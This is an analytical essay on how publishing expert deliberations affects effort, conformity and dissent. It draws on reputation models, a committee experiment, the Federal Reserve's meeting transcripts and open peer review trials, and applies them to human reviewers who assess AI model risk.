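Bengt Holmström built the standard model, published in 1982 and again in 1999. In it, an employer sees a worker's output, which combines talent, effort and luck, but cannot tell the three apart. Good output this year makes the worker look talented and raises later pay, so the worker has a reason to try hard now. The employer expects this effort and allows for it when judging talent, so a worker who slacked off would look less talented than they are. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some mathematical errors in the model, but the results stayed qualitatively the same.

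Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, apply the model to the committee that sets US interest rates. They treat effort as the time that members spend studying the economy before a meeting. In year t, a worker chooses the effort a_t that satisfies

g'(a_t) = Σ β^s h_ε / (h_t + s·h_ε), summed over s = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

- g'(a_t) is the cost of a little more effort, where g is the total cost. It rises with effort, so a larger sum on the right means a harder-working expert.
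- s counts the years ahead, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of a reward worth 1 next year.
- h_t is the precision of what outsiders already know about the worker's talent. Precision is one divided by the variance, so it grows as the worker's record gets longer.
- h_ε is the precision of each new piece of work as a sign of talent. It is low when luck, or a committee's joint signature, hides what the individual did.

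The fraction is the weight outsiders will give this year's work when they judge the worker s years from now. Suppose β is 0.9, a newcomer has an h_t of 1 and a veteran has an h_t of 10. Suppose also that publishing the record, by letting outsiders see who contributed what, raises h_ε from 0.25 to 1. For the newcomer, the first term of the sum rises from 0.9 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.18 to 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45, and the whole sum rises from 0.90 to 1.56. For the veteran, the sum rises from 0.19 to 0.53. If the disutility of effort a is a²/2, each sum equals the worker's effort, so publishing raises the newcomer's effort by 0.66 and the veteran's by 0.34.

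This is the discipline effect. It is usually larger for newcomers, because outsiders have little else to judge them by. But it can be smaller for newcomers if outsiders can already learn most of what they want to know about them from a single piece of work, because a clearer view would then add little.

### Why observed experts may agree too much

A reviewer who prepares well may still hide what they found. Suppose two reviewers must say whether a model is dangerous, and "yes" and "no" seem equally likely beforehand. An outsider thinks each reviewer is equally likely to be skilled, which means being right 90% of the time, or guessing, which means being right 50% of the time. The reviewers' errors are independent, and the outsider never learns who was right.

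1. Two able reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.
2. If at least one of them is guessing, they agree half the time.
3. An able reviewer, paired with a colleague of unknown ability, therefore agrees with a probability of 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.66. For a guesser the figure is 0.50.
4. Across all pairs, the chance of agreement is 0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.58.
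5. By Bayes' rule, agreement raises the estimate that a given reviewer is able from 50% to 0.33/0.58, or about 57%. Disagreement lowers it to 0.17/0.42, or about 40%.

Suppose the second reviewer hears the first call the model safe but privately suspects that it is not. If outsiders take reviews at face value, dropping the objection leaves the second reviewer's reputation about 16 percentage points higher than voicing it would. This is the conformity effect, and it deprives the company of a warning. Honest reviewers would disagree in 42% of cases, and each disagreement is a reason to test further. When honest reviewers agree, they are right 84% of the time, but if the second always copies the first, their agreement is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

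The temptation to misreport depends on whether one reviewer sees the other's answer first. If both write before seeing each other's answers, each reviewer's honest view is also the best guess at what the other will write. Honesty then leaves a reviewer's expected reputation at 50%, and misreporting lowers it to 47%. A company can collect views this way whatever it later decides to publish.

Even a lone reviewer may conform if outsiders expect a particular answer. Prat (2003), in *The wrong kind of transparency*, argues that an expert whose actions are visible has an incentive to disregard useful private evidence and act as people expect an able expert to act. Suppose outsiders are initially 60% confident that the model is safe. An able reviewer would call it safe 58% of the time and a guesser 50%, so outsiders put the chance that the reviewer is able at 54% after "safe" and 46% after "dangerous".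 A reviewer of unknown ability whose own evidence points to danger should think danger 61% likely, but will look more able by saying "safe".

The incentive reverses if outsiders later learn the truth. They then put the chance that a reviewer is able at 64% if the reviewer was right and 17% if the reviewer was wrong. The same reviewer can expect an average rating of 46% from giving the honest answer and 35% from giving the popular one. In his 2002 version, Prat separates observing an expert's action from observing its consequences, and finds that the two complement each other. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) summarises Prat's 2005 article as showing that the employer always gains from seeing the consequences but can lose from seeing the action. On this argument, publishing verdicts is safest where later events will show who was right.

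### United fronts and contrarians

Keeping the discussion secret does not remove these pressures. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) models a two-member committee whose decision is all the public sees. The members care about making the right decision and about looking competent, and they do not know how able they are. Able members always read the evidence correctly, so if the two disagree, at least one is not able. The committee should go ahead with a risky project only if both members favour it.

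Going ahead then shows the public that the members agreed, while holding back may conceal a split. If half of all experts are able, the formulas in the 2005 working paper put a member's reputation at 60% after going ahead and 45% after holding back. Members who care enough about the difference will sometimes go ahead on split evidence. They are most likely to do this in borderline cases, where a wrong decision does the least expected harm.

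The direction of the error depends on the committee's decision rule. A company that releases a model only when all the evidence is favourable gives its reviewers a reputational reason to approve it. If it halts a release only when all the evidence is bad, halting makes the reviewers look more impressive. Whatever they decide, the reviewers will afterwards claim they all agreed, so outsiders learn nothing from the claim. This weakens the case for publishing only conclusions, because the publisher can hide a split that would have worried readers and can gain by appearing united.

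Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, tested this model on 282 people. Evaluators judged committee members' ability without learning whether the decision had been right. When members' pay depended on those judgements, 71% of their statements to evaluators were "very confident" and 3% expressed doubt, compared with 28% and 8% when it did not. Contrary to the model, committees paid this way went ahead on split evidence no more often than the others. Evaluators also learned more about ability from decisions and statements together than from decisions alone, even when the statements were inflated.

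Experts who know how good they are may behave differently. If weak experts always follow the expected view, only strong ones contradict it, so a weak expert can look strong by contradicting it too. Hansen and colleagues report that Levy showed in 2007 that transparency makes such committee members take contrarian positions more often. A reviewer could therefore publish a dissent to look competent rather than out of real disagreement. Under observation, reviewers who are unsure of their ability tend to conform, while those who know it may exaggerate their disagreement. AI risk assessment probably has both kinds. A virologist knows a good deal about the limits of their knowledge of viruses, but nobody has much experience judging whether an AI system is concealing its goals.

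### The meeting before the meeting

Swank and colleagues model a committee that must publish a word-for-word transcript. If members spoke only in the recorded meeting, publication would be the better policy in this model. Their statements would already have fixed their reputations, so they would have nothing to gain by distorting the decision.

But dissent damages a lone dissenter's reputation. Suppose there are three members, half of all experts are able, and able experts are always right. If all three agree, outsiders think each is 64% likely to be able. If they split two to one, that estimate is 50% for each member of the majority and 17% for the dissenter. Two members who work in the same building can therefore gain by discussing their views first and presenting a single one.

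If all three attend this unrecorded "pre-meeting", the transcript shows unanimous support and the public is no better informed than before. If the third member works elsewhere, the other two may settle the matter without that person's evidence. Swank and colleagues conclude that a public meeting with such a pre-meeting is typically worse for society than a closed one, although the public learns more about disagreement between the pair and the absent member. Members have no reason to hold a pre-meeting if they care little about reputation and the absent member's evidence could decide the matter.

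In an AI company, the person who misses informal discussions is likely to be the external reviewer. Embedded evaluators can hear at least some of them.

Removing names from the transcript protects dissenters from the public but may expose them to more pressure from colleagues. If the transcript reported a two-to-one split without names, outsiders would put each of the three members at 39%. With names, they would put the dissenter at 17% and the other two at 50%. Anonymity would therefore give the majority a stronger motive to talk the dissenter round. On a larger panel, each member of the majority would lose less from an anonymous dissent.

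### An experiment with red and blue jars

*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2018) tested observed committees directly. According to the 2016 manuscript, 132 students in Zurich played 20 rounds in groups of three, with two voters and an observer. A coin toss selected either a blue jar, with 11 blue balls and 9 red ones, or a red jar with the reverse. Each voter had a 25% chance of being well informed, which meant receiving a ball that matched the jar's color. Otherwise, the voter received a random ball from the jar, which matched its color 55% of the time.

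The two voters simultaneously told each other a colour or declined to, then chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The group chose red only if both voted red; otherwise it kept blue, the status quo. The observer learned the jar's true colour and estimated how likely each voter was to be well informed.

Voters earned two points for each percentage point of that estimate and nothing for a correct decision. The computer drew four of the twenty rounds for payment, and an estimate of 60% in one of those rounds was worth 18 Swiss francs. Observers earned up to 100 points for an accurate estimate and one to three more for a correct group decision. Participants earned an average of 47 francs, plus 10 for attending.

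Under secrecy, the observer saw only the group's decision. Under "mild transparency", the observer also saw how each person voted. Under full transparency, the observer saw the messages and the chat as well.

| | Secrecy | Mild transparency | Full transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest first message, well-informed voters | 100% | 76.0% | 97.9% |
| Honest first message, other voters | 97.5% | 93.2% | 81.2% |
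| False claims, among voters who claimed to be well informed | 0.7% | 7.8% | 51.4% |
| Correct decisions, blue jar | 71.7% | 84.5% | 84.2% |
| Correct decisions, red jar | 74.2% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| Correct decisions, overall | 73.0% | 69.2% | 66.7% |

The overall drop of about six points from secrecy to full transparency is only slightly larger than its standard error of about five. There is much stronger evidence that transparency changed the kinds of mistakes committees made. Observed committees were better at keeping blue when blue was right, but much worse at changing to red when they should have. When a partner claimed to be well informed and reported the opposite colour, poorly informed voters always switched under secrecy, but only 47% did so under full transparency, because switching revealed that they had known little.

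For an AI company, the consequences depend on what happens when the panel is not unanimous. If releasing a model requires the whole panel's approval, the same pattern would block some good releases as well as some bad ones. If stopping a release requires the whole panel's agreement, publication could make necessary stops rarer.

Participants departed from the model in several ways:

- Mild transparency was supposed to work as well as secrecy. Instead, 19% of well-informed voters lied about their colour, apparently so that they would stand out from a misled partner. Once the observer could see individual votes, a wrong group decision no longer hurt them.
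- Under full transparency, people were more honest than the model predicted. About half the claims to be well informed were true, whereas only a quarter would have been if the claims had carried no information. The model also predicted that no poorly informed voter would switch. Some people may simply dislike lying, and switching cost them little when the partner claimed to be well informed, about 0.65 francs on average.
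- Observers were too generous. Their average estimates ranged from 36% to 42%, when the true share was 25%, and they gave some credit even to voters whose wrong vote proved that they were not well informed.

A 2015 version of the paper compares mild transparency to a committee that holds a secret pre-meeting and then stages a public meeting and vote. In theory, the private talk should restore candour, but in the laboratory it did so only partly, and decisions were about as poor as when everything was public.

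The experiment could not detect any discipline effect, because voters were given their information and could not work harder to get more. It therefore measures a drawback of observation but not the main benefit.

### How well the models fit AI risk assessment

The models assume that experts repeatedly do similar work for people who remember it. Anthropic's regular risk reports and METR's repeated reviews of them fit this assumption well enough. The field is young and few assessors have long public records, so disclosure's effects on both discipline and conformity should be strong. Hansen and colleagues expect both effects to be larger for inexperienced people, and they tested this prediction on the Federal Reserve's transcripts.

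The students in Zurich learned the colour of the jar within minutes, but feedback on AI risk assessments is much weaker. Suppose that one reviewer puts the chance of a catastrophe from a new model at 5% and another at 0.1%. If no catastrophe follows, an observer who trusted them equally should now favour the second by only 51 to 49. It would take about 60 such models, all harmless, to bring the odds to 20 to 1. And if the first reviewer persuades the company to withhold a model, nobody may ever learn whether it was dangerous. This is closer to the setting that Renes and Visser studied, in which experts benefit from showing confidence because nobody can check it. By Prat's reasoning, publishing verdicts also encourages conformity most in this setting.

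Assessors can get some feedback by recording smaller predictions with dates. Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6, for example, asked about the next three months. A forecast like that can prove wrong while people still remember who made it, and a record of many such forecasts lets outsiders judge a reviewer by accuracy, which is a better measure than agreement.

In the basic models, the audience wants only to know which experts are able. An AI company also wants to sell its product, so it has a stake in what its reviewers conclude, and this is the largest departure from those models. When deliberations are secret, a reviewer's only audience is colleagues and managers, but people conform to them too. Visser and Swank, drawing on Irving Janis's study of the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, recount that the historian Arthur Schlesinger held back objections in the closed White House meetings before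 the invasion for fear of seeming presumptuous.

Colleagues can also be a useful audience. Swank and Visser (2018), in *Committees as Active Audiences*, find that the wish to impress fellow members motivates preparation more strongly than the wish to impress outsiders who see only the decision, and that this motive grows with the size of the committee. But if everyone already expects one answer, as at a company whose earlier models were all judged low risk, the same wish can lead members to give that answer.

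Opening the record gives reviewers a second audience, which may value dissent that their employer would rather not have. Fehrler and Hughes note that other models of committees with biased members suggest transparency can limit the bias, though some information is lost. But the new audience may also prefer a particular answer. Reviewers could gain by sounding alarmed if they hope to work for a safety organisation, or by sounding calm if they hope for promotion.

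The formal models also leave out the reasons a reviewer can give. Observers in the models judge experts by their verdicts and claims of ability, so they treat a lone dissenter as probably less able. A virologist who reads Adeyemi's memo can check whether the gap between the groups was still widening after two hours, and can think better of Adeyemi for noticing. The predicted penalty for dissent therefore applies most directly to a published list of votes, and least to a published argument whose readers can follow it.

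## A natural experiment: the Federal Reserve's meeting transcripts

The best evidence from a real committee comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) meets about eight times a year to set interest rates. Seven governors and the presidents of twelve regional Reserve Banks take part in the discussion, though only twelve of the nineteen vote at any one meeting. In late 1993 the participants learned that outsiders would read what they said, and economists have since compared what was said in meetings before and after that point.

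### How the committee learned about its own archive

Since the mid-1970s, staff had taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes. Hansen and colleagues recount that staff did record over them, but only after typing up a nearly verbatim text and keeping a copy.

In 1993 Representative Henry Gonzalez, angry that the Fed was secretive yet leaked sensitive information to markets, pressed it to open up. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, warned the House Banking Committee against publishing a verbatim record of the Fed's meetings. He said that members tried out new ideas there, rejected many of them and changed their minds as evidence emerged, and that they could not do so if half-formed thoughts soon became public. He feared that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". He also worried that markets would react to the Fed's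 plans and leave it less free to change them.

Most members found out about the archive during a conference call on 15 October 1993, while preparing for a hearing. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years. It formally extended the rule to future meetings in February 1995, according to Hansen and colleagues, though *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) dates the extension a year earlier. The exact date matters little, because from November 1993 members could expect people to read their words eventually.

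Researchers can rarely compare secret deliberation with public deliberation, because secret deliberation usually leaves no record. The Fed transcripts cover both, from the same committee and largely the same people. The change also came from political pressure, not dissatisfaction with the meetings. Two members had heard about the transcripts a few months earlier, and a third later testified to having known since 1989, so the change was not a complete surprise. But Iaryczower and colleagues got similar results when they left out 1993. A more serious weakness is that there is only one committee and one date, so anything else that changed around the end of 1993 could be mistaken for an effect of publication.

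### Did members stop disagreeing?

Formal votes understate disagreement on the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Between 1970 and 2008, members dissented in 7% of votes, but 22% of the recommendations they voiced in discussion differed from the final decision. The economist Ellen Meade therefore read the transcripts of 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each speaker accepted Chairman Alan Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower rate.

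Meade and Stasavage (2004; journal version 2008), in *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent*, used these records to show that publication made members more reluctant to disagree, both on the current interest rate and on the "bias", the committee's stated leaning for future decisions. Iaryczower and colleagues later found the same pattern in a much longer run of meetings. Before the change, governors' recommendations differed from the chair's by at least a quarter of a percentage point 29% of the time. Afterwards the rate was about 10 percentage points lower for governors and 2 to 4 points lower for presidents.

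Comparing disagreement before and after 1993 cannot show why it fell, because the economy changed too. If members hid their disagreements to protect their reputations, newcomers should have changed most. Hansen and colleagues tested this using Meade's record of who dissented. Newcomers appeared to dissent less often after 1993 than their experienced colleagues, but the difference was not statistically significant.

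Swank and colleagues looked for signs of the pre-meetings their model predicts. From Meade's data and anecdotal evidence, they concluded that part of the debate had probably moved out of the formal meeting. Governors have offices in the same buildings, while the presidents are spread across the country, so a pre-meeting would bring the governors' views closer together and leave the presidents out. The larger fall in governors' disagreement fits this account. It also fits a simpler explanation based on reputation, since Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that the typical governor cares more about reputation than the typical president does.

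Some private contact did take place. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. But a 1976 open-government law, which the FOMC largely follows, rules out a pre-meeting of the whole committee. And when Hansen and colleagues restricted their analysis to the presidents, who had the fewest chances to meet informally, their results became stronger. Pre-meetings among governors therefore cannot explain all the changes in the transcripts.

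Governors' formal dissents nearly disappeared between 1994 and 2013. Edward Gramlich in 2002 and Mark Olson in 2005 were among the few governors who dissented, while Reserve Bank presidents continued to vote against the chair. Publishing the transcripts is a weak explanation for the governors' silence, because the Fed already published members' votes before 1993 and dissents were therefore already public.

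Several other things changed at about the same time. In February 1994 the Fed began announcing rate changes the same day it made them, and since 2002 the announcement has named the dissenters, which makes a dissent immediate news. President Clinton appointed governors with more academic backgrounds, who may have agreed with one another more often. The economy was also calmer. The gap between the highest and lowest rates that members recommended at a meeting averaged 1.72 percentage points under Paul Volcker, chairman until 1987, and 0.21 points under Greenspan. Governors began to dissent again in 2024, when Michelle Bowman voted against a large rate cut, even though the Fed was still publishing transcripts after a five-year delay. The transcripts may have contributed to the long period without dissents from governors, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

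### Better prepared, but less spontaneous

Counting dissents can reveal conformity but not better preparation. Hansen and colleagues looked for both by measuring how members spoke. They focused on the four years on either side of the change and on the 19 people who were members when it happened. They separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members present their reading of the economy, which they have had weeks to prepare. In the second, they respond to the chair's proposal for interest rates and have to improvise more. Better preparation should show up mainly in the first part, and conformity in the second.

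For each measure, they calculated the average change after November 1993 and how much more a newcomer changed than a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed. The comparison with colleagues removes the effect of anything that affected everyone equally, such as a recession. The table gives both results as a percentage of the measure's average before that date.

| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
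|---|---|---|
| **All members, after compared with before** | | |
| Words | +10% (weak evidence) | +30% |
| Separate statements | no clear change | −16% |
| Questions | no clear change | −29% |
| Numbers quoted | +53% | +45% |
| **Newcomers, relative to experienced colleagues** | | |
| Words | no clear change | no clear change |
| Separate statements | no clear change | −34% |
| Questions | no clear change | −52% |
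| Numbers quoted | +48% | +78% |

Members spoke at greater length about interest rates, but they spoke less often and asked fewer questions. It looks as if they were reading from prepared remarks, much as Greenspan had predicted. But part of the change may come from editing. After 1993 the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly for readability, and removing short interruptions would have made the meetings look more scripted than they were. Comparing newcomers with their colleagues helps correct for this, unless the editors treated the two groups differently.

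Hansen and colleagues measured what members talked about with a program that grouped words that tend to occur together into 40 topics, such as inflation and trade. After 1993, newcomers raised a wider range of topics in the discussion of the economy, relative to experienced members, and used more data-related language. In the discussion of interest rates, they kept to fewer topics, and their estimated chance of agreeing with Greenspan rose by about 3 percentage points. Newcomers therefore seem to have brought more information to meetings but challenged the chair less.

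The evidence for better preparation is weaker than it appears in the table. Hansen and colleagues checked their result by repeating the analysis on earlier meetings, as if the change had happened in October 1990. Newcomers' use of numbers in the discussion of the economy rose about as much around this false date as around the real one. The rise around the false date was not statistically significant, and Hansen and colleagues attributed it to chance, partly because newcomers' use of data topics moved in the opposite direction. Even so, it casts some doubt on whether the real change caused the later rise.

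To judge whether better preparation or conformity mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured influence. Members scored highly if their colleagues, especially influential ones, went on to discuss the topics they raised. After 1993, newcomers gained influence relative to experienced members, both within a meeting and from one meeting to the next, and they gained influence over Greenspan too. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. That is reasonable if colleagues take up a topic because it is informative. But a newcomer who correctly guessed what Greenspan wanted to discuss would also score highly, and the measure doesn't show whether the committee's decisions improved.

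### Fewer dissents and better recommendations

Iaryczower and colleagues tried to measure decisions directly. They collected 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008 and classed each as "hawkish", for a higher interest rate, or "dovish", for a lower one. In their model a hawkish recommendation is correct in a boom and a dovish one in a recession. Some members are experts who know which it is. The others have imperfect evidence and want outsiders to take them for experts. Such a member makes a hawkish recommendation when

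P ≥ π + Δ × R.

- P is the probability of a boom, given the member's evidence.
- π is how sure of a boom the member would need to be if reputation did not matter. It is below one half for a hawk and above one half for a dove.
- Δ is the weight the member gives to reputation, relative to getting the decision right.
- R is how much better the member can expect to look after a dovish recommendation than after a hawkish one.

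When meetings are secret, outsiders see only the committee's decision, so reputation (R) matters only if the member's view might tip that decision. When meetings are public, every recommendation affects the reputation of the member who makes it. Outsiders know roughly who the hawks are, so they are not impressed when a hawk calls for higher rates again. R is then positive for the hawk, who starts to demand stronger evidence before recommending higher rates. A dove becomes more willing to recommend them. Both are imitating an expert, who would have no leaning.

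Members can then dissent less and be right more often. Suppose, for example, that booms and recessions are equally likely, and that an unbiased member judges them correctly 77% of the time. A hawk with equally good evidence wants higher rates whenever a boom is at least 30% likely, and a dove only when it is at least 70% likely. Each is right 74% of the time, and if their errors are independent, they disagree at 44% of meetings. If both adopt a threshold of 50%, each is right 77% of the time and they disagree at 35% of meetings. The disagreement they lost came from their leanings, not their evidence. This differs from the conformity in the formal models, where a reviewer with real evidence of danger keeps quiet.

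According to the estimates, the benefit of moderating biases outweighed the harmful effects of reputation. Recommendations were better under secrecy in booms and under publicity in recessions. When booms and recessions are weighted by their likelihood, publicity raised the chance of a correct recommendation throughout the period. Someone who cared much more about avoiding mistakes in booms than in recessions could still prefer secrecy.

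These results depend on some strong assumptions. There is no outside standard for which recommendations were correct, so Iaryczower and colleagues infer whether each meeting took place in a boom or a recession from staff forecasts, other economic data and the recommendations themselves. They assume that members' errors are otherwise independent. If publication led members to copy one another, the extra agreement could look like extra accuracy. They also hold the quality of each member's evidence fixed across the two periods, because they think strong staff support makes Fed members' own effort matter less. Their model therefore leaves out the better preparation that Hansen and colleagues consider the main benefit of publication. Both studies support publication, but for different reasons, and neither confirms the other's explanation.

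The estimates are also for individual recommendations, and a committee may gain less than its members do. Suppose a third, unbiased member joins the hawk and the dove in the example, and the majority decides. The committee is right 86% of the time before the hawk and the dove moderate their views and 87% afterwards. The gain is small because their opposite leanings had already partly cancelled out.

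One clear drawback of publicity was that presidents' recommendations began to follow unemployment in their own regions. In the model, the typical president recommends a rate 0.14 percentage points above the committee's choice when regional unemployment is 3 points below the national rate, and 0.14 points below the committee's choice when it is about 3 points above. Iaryczower and colleagues found no significant link under secrecy. Presidents seem to have wanted to look good to people at home as well as to the country, and the model implies that they made more mistakes as a result.

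### The five-year delay and the Bank of England's alternative

All these effects arose even though the Fed withholds the transcripts for five years. The delay removes much of the danger Greenspan saw in showing markets the committee's plans, since five-year-old plans have little effect on prices. But members still have reason to worry about their reputations. Governors can serve for up to 14 years and presidents for several five-year terms, so many members are still in office, or looking for their next job, when their words appear. A longer delay would presumably weaken the incentives to prepare and to conform, but the Fed has used only one delay, so we cannot tell from its history how quickly either would fade.

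In *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, Meade told Hays that when the Fed settled on a five-year delay, a main concern was how long members needed the delay to be so that they would not fear publication. She would not shorten the delay. But Hetzel, a former Richmond Fed official, wants the transcripts and the staff's main briefing document released sooner to make the Fed more accountable, according to *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency* (Koroes, 2026).

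The Bank of England chose a different compromise after a 2014 review by Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor. Its rate-setting committee met over two days, reviewing the economy on the first and debating interest rates on the second. Warsh advised the Bank to stop recording the first day, so that members could voice half-formed judgements without worrying how these would look later, and to summarise that day well in the minutes. He recommended transcribing the second day, when members arrive with a position to defend, and publishing the transcript after several years. The Bank accepted his advice and, according to Meade, set the delay at seven or eight years.

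The first day became, in effect, an official pre-meeting that every member attends, so no one's evidence is left out. Yet the findings from the Fed partly count against this division. The gains in preparation appeared mainly in discussions of the economy, which the Bank keeps private, while the signs of conformity appeared in discussions of interest rates, which it publishes. Warsh's plan protects members' freedom to explore ideas, but may reduce the pressure on them to prepare. It also suits a committee whose members each answer to Parliament for their own views, whereas the Fed's committee, as Meade points out, answers to Congress as a body.

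Warsh, who became chairman of the Fed in May 2026, said at his confirmation hearing that he would like its meetings to resemble a family feud. Meade thinks he could propose leaving the first day of Fed meetings unrecorded too, though he would probably need the committee's support and would have to consult Congress. She is not sure the meetings need it. Members speak for longer and interrupt each other less than before 1993, but people can also debate using prepared statements.

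So far there is no sign that the Fed has changed its transcript policy. In June, Warsh set up five task forces, including one on communications, and hoped that most would finish by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations* (2026). In November the Fed decided that from 2028 it will vote on interest rates at only six meetings a year. Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026) describes that change and Warsh's reluctance to explain his views in public, but does not mention transcripts. Hetzel called for earlier publication at the end of October, which also suggests that the delay was still in force.

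### What carries over to AI assessments

The lesson from the Fed that applies most easily to AI companies is to keep the records. If the Fed's staff had destroyed the typed copies along with the tapes, nobody could have tested Greenspan's warning. An AI company that keeps its reviewers' memos and votes, even confidentially, lets someone check later whether publication changed what reviewers wrote or how they voted. The company should tell its staff what it keeps, though. The Fed could surprise its members only once, and reviewers who discover a secret archive may put less in writing afterwards.

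A test report or a memo like Adeyemi's resembles the prepared statement on the economy in the Fed's meetings, where publication seems to have encouraged more work. A conversation where reviewers try out possible threats is more like the open exchange that faded after 1993. If a company publishes any of this material, that is a reason to start with written assessments and objections rather than recordings of discussions.

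Fed governors are hard to remove and can dissent without losing their jobs. AI reviewers have much less protection, so publication might make them more cautious than it made the FOMC. Publication might also do more good, if reviewers currently lean towards release and an outside audience moderated them as it moderated the hawks and doves. But the Reserve Bank presidents' attention to regional unemployment suggests that people on the record tailor what they say to the readers who matter to their careers. AI companies also have no equivalent of the open-government law that the FOMC largely follows, so there is less to stop reviewers from holding an unrecorded meeting beforehand.

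The finding about accuracy is the hardest to apply to AI. In Iaryczower and colleagues' model, hawks and doves lean away from a correct answer that an expert would know. No expert knows how likely a new AI model is to cause a catastrophe, so a reviewer who moves towards the middle may be correcting a bias or dropping a warning. Publicity also reduced one kind of mistake at the Fed while increasing another. For AI, wrongly releasing a dangerous model could be far worse than wrongly delaying a safe one, and we can't tell from the Fed's experience which mistake publication would make rarer.

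A five-year delay would also be less useful for AI risk reports than for the FOMC, which still faces much the same problem five years later and can learn from how it argued last time. Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, so the company would have published another ten to twenty by the time the comments on one report appeared. The comments would come too late to correct a mistake about a model while it was still in use. A company could instead release them after an event such as the model's withdrawal. The Fed's transcripts provide no evidence about these shorter delays, though, and a reviewer who expects publication within a year may well be more guarded than one who expects it after five.

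## Trials and journal data on open peer review

The Federal Reserve released its members' words and names together, so nobody can tell from its transcripts which one changed members' behaviour. Scientific journals have tried disclosing each separately. Before a journal accepts a paper, its editors ask other scientists, called reviewers or referees, to report on it and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. Traditionally, journals don't publish these reports, and they send them to the authors without the reviewers' names. Since the late 1990s many journals have relaxed one or both of these rules, and a few have tested the change in randomised trials.

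### Publishing the report or naming the reviewer

"Open peer review" can mean publishing the reviews or naming the reviewers. *Survey on open peer review* (Ross-Hellauer, Deppe and Schmidt, 2017) calls the first "open reports" and the second "open identities". Most of the 3,062 respondents supported open reports. They opposed telling authors who the reviewers were, and more than half thought it would make peer review worse. The survey probably attracted people who already liked new ways of publishing, so scientists in general may be even warier of naming reviewers.

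Supporters of naming reviewers hope it will make them more careful and polite, and help readers spot conflicts of interest. In *The present and future of peer review*, Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025) point to the risk that named reviewers will go easy on powerful researchers who could later retaliate. Junior reviewers have the most to fear. If the journal publishes reviews without names, reviewers still have a reason to write carefully, but authors do not know whom to blame.

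### Trials that gave authors the reviewer's name

*Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reports a trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. In early 1998 the journal sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers and randomly chose one to be named to the authors. Two editors, who did not know which reviewer had been chosen, scored both reviews from 1 to 5 on points such as whether the reviewer had examined the methods and supported each criticism. The *British Journal of Psychiatry* published a similar trial in 2000. The journal first asked 322 reviewers whether they would accept being named, and 245 agreed. Each time one of them reviewed a paper, a random draw determined whether the authors would learn the reviewer's name.

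| | *BMJ* | *British Journal of Psychiatry* |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews scored | 226 | 358 |
| Average quality, named and unnamed | 3.09 and 3.06 | 3.35 and 3.14 |
| Recommended rejection, named and unnamed | 40% and 48% | 18% and 33% |
| Time spent, named and unnamed | no significant difference | 2.05 and 1.65 hours |

None of the *BMJ* differences in the table was statistically significant, and all the psychiatry ones were. Both journals had decided beforehand that a gap in quality of less than 0.4 points would not matter to an editor, and the gap was smaller than that in both trials.

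Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, pooled these trials with four others, two from the *BMJ* and one each from medical journals in India and Denmark. They compared review quality using the standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group). This lets researchers combine trials that used different scales. The pooled difference was 0.14 in favour of named reviews (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.24). Scores in the *BMJ* trial had a standard deviation of about 0.7, so 0.14 amounts to a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. If an editor drew one named and one unnamed review at random, the named one would be better about 54% of the time.

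Bruce and colleagues found that naming reviewers cut the odds of a recommendation to reject by almost half (odds ratio 0.56). The odds are the chance that a reviewer recommends rejection divided by the chance that the reviewer does not. If unnamed reviewers recommend rejecting 48% of papers, as at the *BMJ*, this ratio implies that named reviewers would recommend rejecting 34%. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.33 to 0.94, which on the same assumption means a rate anywhere from 23% to 46%. About two thirds of the variation in the trials' results was more than chance would explain, so 0.56 is an average of effects that probably differ from journal to journal.

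Named reviewers appear to write very slightly better reports and to reach kinder verdicts. Bruce and colleagues point out that no trial checked whether the papers that reviewers wanted to reject deserved it, so naming could have made reviewers either timid or fairer. The quality scores do not settle this, because an editor can give high marks to a thorough, constructive review that is wrong. An earlier *BMJ* trial came closer to testing accuracy. The journal's editors planted errors in a paper and sent it out for review. According to van Rooyen and colleagues, reviewers who expected to be named found no more of the errors than the others did. This is probably the most relevant result for a panel that has to find flaws in a safety argument.

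### Who agreed to take part

In the *BMJ* trial, 35% of reviewers declined when the journal asked to name them, compared with 23% of those promised anonymity. The editors replaced everyone who declined, so the named group lost more of the people who disliked being named, and the two groups were no longer quite alike. If people who are happy to sign reviews are also more generous, named reviewers would reject less often in the trial even if naming changed nobody's mind.

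The psychiatry trial avoids this problem, because all its reviewers had agreed to sign before their reviews were randomly assigned to be signed or unsigned. It also found the larger drop in rejections, from 33% to 18%, which is good evidence that being named itself made reviewers more lenient. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it would be if each review had a different author, since only 135 people wrote the reviews and six of them wrote more than ten each.

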